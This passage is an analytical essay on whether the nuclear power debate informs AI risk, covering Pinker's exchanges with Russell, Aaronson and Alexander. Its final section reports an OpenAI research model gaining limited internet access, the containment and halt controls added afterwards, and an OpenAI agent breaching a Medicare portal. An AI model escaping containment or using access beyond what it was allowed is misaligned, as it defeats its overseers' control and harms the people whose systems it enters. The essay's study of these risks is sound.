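Reactors were also getting more expensive to build. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in American construction costs from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules accounted for only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that costs rose even in France, Pinker's model country, where the state pushed through a standardized program despite protests.

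Public fear may still have contributed to the slowdown, even though the slowdown began early. Slovic and colleagues wrote that opponents had caused costly delays in licensing and construction before Three Mile Island. Delays add interest, and rules that change during construction force builders to redo work, so some of what looks like poor management began as a response to public pressure. Rising costs are also not inevitable, since Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell in South Korea.

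Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2025) make the boldest estimate of the damage. They attribute a large drop in reactor construction, mostly in democracies, to Chernobyl, and calculate that the world lost 318 million years of life because those reactors weren't built. Their figure depends heavily on how many reactors countries would have built without the accident, which is hard to know because American orders had already stopped.

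Fear was decisive in some places. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a reactor they had already built, and Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. In the United States, fear seems to have been one of several causes, and probably not the largest.

### Did fear make reactors safer?

If public pressure forced operators to be careful, the low death toll is partly a result of the fear, so it doesn't prove that nobody needed to worry.

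There is some evidence for this. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the government's standards for emergency cooling systems. Public hearings revealed that some of the government's own experts shared the group's doubts, and regulators tightened the standards in 1973. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and regulators demanded better training and control rooms. The Soviet Union, where citizens could not campaign against a reactor, built Chernobyl without the full containment structure that was standard in the West.

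American engineers were putting reactors inside containment buildings in the 1950s, well before a mass movement against nuclear power existed. Much of the safety came from experts' own worries. Public fear can make operators less candid. Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima, admitted in 2012 that it had put off safety measures partly because it feared alarming local people and encouraging lawsuits.

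No one knows how much public fear contributed to the low death toll. The fear probably did more good when it led to better reactors than when it closed working ones. Germany's closures removed a small risk of an accident at home, but they didn't help anyone learn to run a reactor more safely.

### Public support now

Dread of nuclear power has proved less permanent than the early research suggested. Gallup found 61 percent of Americans in favor of nuclear energy in 2025, up from 44 percent in 2016. The Pew Research Center found 59 percent in favor of building more plants, up from 43 percent in 2020.

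German opinion has moved further. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. In April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent thought the decision was wrong. Two years later, a poll for the price-comparison site Verivox found that 55 percent wanted Germany to return to nuclear power.

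## Does the nuclear lesson carry over to AI?

Several of Pinker's critics accept what he says about reactors but doubt that it has any bearing on AI. Some think he draws the wrong lesson from nuclear power, and others think the lesson is right but AI is too different for it to apply.

### What Russell takes from the same accidents

Stuart Russell thinks nuclear power suffered because people paid too little attention to its risks. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he blames the accidents for the industry's decline, noting that from 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much new capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. Similarly, he expects that nobody will get the benefits of AI if developers don't control its risks. He was also the first to bring up nuclear power in the 2020 conversation with Pinker, where he called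 it "an object lesson."

The history supports him only in part, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before any of the three accidents. In countries that did turn against nuclear power after an accident, such as Italy and Germany, the shift took both a meltdown and a strong public reaction. Russell wants engineers to prevent the meltdown, while Pinker wants the public to react more calmly. Either change might have kept the reactors running, so these cases don't favor either view.

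Russell disagrees with Pinker mainly about the culture of safety, which Pinker expects to deal with AI's dangers. Russell says that such a culture consists of people pointing out how a system could fail. In a reactor cooled by molten sodium, for example, an engineer should ask what would happen if the sodium touched the water on the turbine side, and nobody would accuse that engineer of opposing electricity. Russell told Pinker that trying to make AI safe without mentioning the problem was more like the culture of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

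The failure Russell describes comes from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and it looks for the best way to achieve it. But people can't list everything they care about. Nobody would think to specify the color of the sky, he says, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful machine will tend to push anything left out of its objective to an extreme if doing so helps achieve that objective.

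Pinker argued that real designs balance several goals. Russell replied that even a thousand goals add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that this ranking can still leave out something important.

Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the AI community's common sense. But he denied that ordinary safety engineering includes stories about an AI that gives everyone tumors to study cancer. He called such stories "speculations on how the human species might end." He also said that AI funding was not paying for machines that could kidnap people.

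That complaint about the stories is fair, and Russell himself describes the paper-clip scenario as a thought experiment. But it is a weaker reason to exclude extinction from safety engineering altogether. Engineers can study a failure, however bad, if someone can describe a believable way for it to happen. The American government's reactor safety study, for example, estimated how many people the worst credible accident would kill.

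They also disagree about how much testing can catch. Russell said that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic bug. An AI that acts in the world is much harder to test, since the tester would have to simulate the world too. Pinker argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything an AI might do, it is also too complicated for an AI to outsmart everyone. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could be all-knowing, but people have done enormous harm without being all-knowing, and perhaps a machine could too.

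Russell's last example was Japan. He said people could blame Chernobyl on Soviet corruption and corner-cutting, but Japan's nuclear industry was sophisticated and cared about safety, and it still failed. He is probably too generous to Tepco, which admitted putting off safety measures before the Fukushima accident. Tepco's admission hardly helps Pinker's argument, though, because he trusts advanced societies to look after safety.

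A better answer for Pinker is that Fukushima's radiation killed very few people. A society can survive some lapses in its safety culture when the worst failures are that limited.

Russell nevertheless told Pinker that he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make AI safe or restrict it. His optimism therefore depends on the first serious failures being small enough to survive.

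### When the loss could be everything

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Steven Pinker about nuclear power, and he praised Pinker's book in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson wrote that anti-nuclear activists had forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels, and that their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be." He offered this as a warning to people who want to stop AI.

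Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered him in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He granted that opposing nuclear power had been a mistake and that technology is usually a great bet. But he argued that nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good, and that building a technology that could destroy the world is such a bet.

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at double or nothing and wins 75 percent of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, but a gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row will lose it all unless all ten bets win, and the chance of that is 0.75 to the power of 10, or 5.6 percent. The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet. For double-or-nothing bets, the fraction of the gambler's money to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.75 − 0.25, or half each time.

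| After ten bets | Staking everything | Staking half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average result | 58 times the starting money | 9 times the starting money |
| Chance of finishing ahead | 5.6% | 78% |
| Worst result | Nothing | About a thousandth of the starting money |

Staking everything has the higher average only because of a roughly 6 percent chance of winning 1,024 times the starting money. The other 94 percent of the time, the gambler loses everything and can't play again.

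On this view, a nuclear accident is a bounded loss, meaning that even a very large one leaves survivors who can recover and learn from it. After Three Mile Island, for example, American utilities began inspecting one another's plants. Human extinction would leave nobody to make such changes.

The comparison has some weak points. A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion keeps betting, but in smaller amounts, and a developer that releases one model at a time and watches the results could claim to be doing the same. Pinker similarly describes engineers who build and test in steps. This approach works as long as people can recover from a failure at any step, which Alexander doubts. Refusing to bet also has a downside, because a world without advanced AI might miss cures that AI could have found.

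The probabilities matter even more. If each bet carried a one-in-a-million chance of ruin instead of one in four, a gambler could stake everything ten times and still have a 99.999 percent chance of surviving. Pinker uses the example of toxic killer gerbils to criticize people who think the size of the loss makes the probability irrelevant. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed billions of such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. His point is that companies are deliberately building powerful AI, so the danger isn't an arbitrary choice from an endless list of possibilities. That is a reason to investigate the risk, though it doesn't show that the risk is large.

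Pinker's usual approach of counting deaths can't settle how large the risk of extinction from AI is. Nuclear power's death rate is informative because reactors have run for decades and had several serious accidents. Extinction can have no such record, since anyone keeping count must belong to a species that has survived so far.

A short record without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 26 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 5 percent. Ten such years would be even weaker evidence for AI, because newer systems are much more capable than older ones.

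Pinker himself reasons this way about nuclear war. He takes the risk seriously even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He could fairly reply that the warheads exist and people know how they kill.

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues that past false alarms don't rule out a new danger. It adds that Pinker begs the question when he complains about wasted resources, because the resources are wasted only if the risk isn't serious.

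### Who is afraid?

Experts in the 1970s worried far less about nuclear power than most of the public did, which makes it easier to call the public's fear a mistake. With AI, many experts are worried too.

The best evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that 72 percent wanted safety research given higher priority, and that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so they had no product to hype. The survey contradicts Pinker's earlier claim that most AI researchers dismiss the threat.

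The public is also worried. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The researchers' numbers deserve less trust than the nuclear experts' ratings, which closely followed annual deaths. AI researchers have no deaths from extinction to count, so their 10 percent figure is a judgment. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and the survey question combined extinction with outcomes that people might survive. Even so, the fear is hard to explain as a layperson's misunderstanding when so many of the people who build the technology share it.

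Experts also disagree with one another. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejects the idea that AI might wipe out humanity by 2030. He says AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, but he thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse.

In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker suggested that intelligent people could wrongly come to fear AI extinction by starting with a couple of assumptions and then continuing to add dubious ones. Such a chain can be weaker than it feels. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent, assuming they are independent. This is a useful caution, but a 33 percent risk of extinction would still be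 alarming, and more than one chain may lead there.

Some critics also object to how Pinker uses other people's work. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, by Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, accuses Pinker of taking at least two quotations completely out of context and of attacking straw men. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has accused him of misusing sources. When Torres repeated his criticism in Salon, Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the website Why Evolution Is True. Misleading quotations would be a reason to check the chapter's sources, but they wouldn't show that AI is dangerous.

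### The letters of autumn 2026

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate and accused him of calling people who fear AI paranoid. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that formal debates reward zingers and are a poor way to find the truth. He denied attacking Alexander personally and said he admired him, but still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous."

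Pinker also repeated his objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to superintelligent machines.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent." In that sense, he wrote, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and at some point the models will pass humans. Psychologists have found that animals' mental abilities tend to rise together, in rats as well as primates. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training.

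Alexander then went through Pinker's record, saying that Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much better. In 2022 both men joined an email debate about whether larger language models would keep improving. GPT-3 couldn't reliably count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. Aaronson, who also took part, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

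In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted they would "improve exponentially." GPT-4 could already do the trophy sum. Alexander writes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker was wrong about this, which matters because the limits of existing systems were one of his reasons for not worrying. But his main argument was that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and better models don't refute that. Alexander's simple argument leads only to machines that are smarter than people, and he needs further steps to show that they would be dangerous.

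Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on November 23. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write. In the passage, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the survivors. Such a detailed story is easy to picture, so Pinker's availability heuristic should make readers careful with it.

He also says that 2027, the year the forecasters considered most likely, was about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the scenario's attack takes place in mid-2030 and the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later than 2027.

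Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The killer gerbils argument doesn't answer odds that high, so Pinker has to attack the estimate itself. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points," according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange. He is right that nobody can derive them from data. But someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide how much caution is worthwhile, and treating the risk as negligible is also a judgment about its size.

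Robbins points to a more concrete disagreement about who will control the chips and electricity that AI needs. Pinker is reassured that people supply them, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. They may agree less than this suggests, since Alexander also thinks a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans will be necessary if safety research falls short.

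### Does OpenAI's safety practice support Pinker or Russell?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

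Pinker could reasonably claim this as an example of the culture of safety. The company noticed a failure, stopped, and changed its methods before resuming. The pause lasted eleven days and was far less disruptive than closing a country's reactors.

But the episode also supports Russell. OpenAI introduced some of these controls only after the containment had failed, much as regulators demanded better control rooms only after Three Mile Island. The controls are also meant for a model that gets out of its developers' control. Pinker considers something close to this too exotic for engineers, but OpenAI is treating it as an engineering problem. Limited internet access is still far from a threat to humanity, and we can infer little from the incident about how likely such a threat is.

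Zack Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a view closer to Pinker's. It discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. Korman argues that the real danger from AI is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". That could be true if the fixation draws attention away from basic security. But some of OpenAI's precautions against extreme risks also improve basic security, because keeping a model off the internet during training prevents an ordinary break-in as well as a more serious escape.
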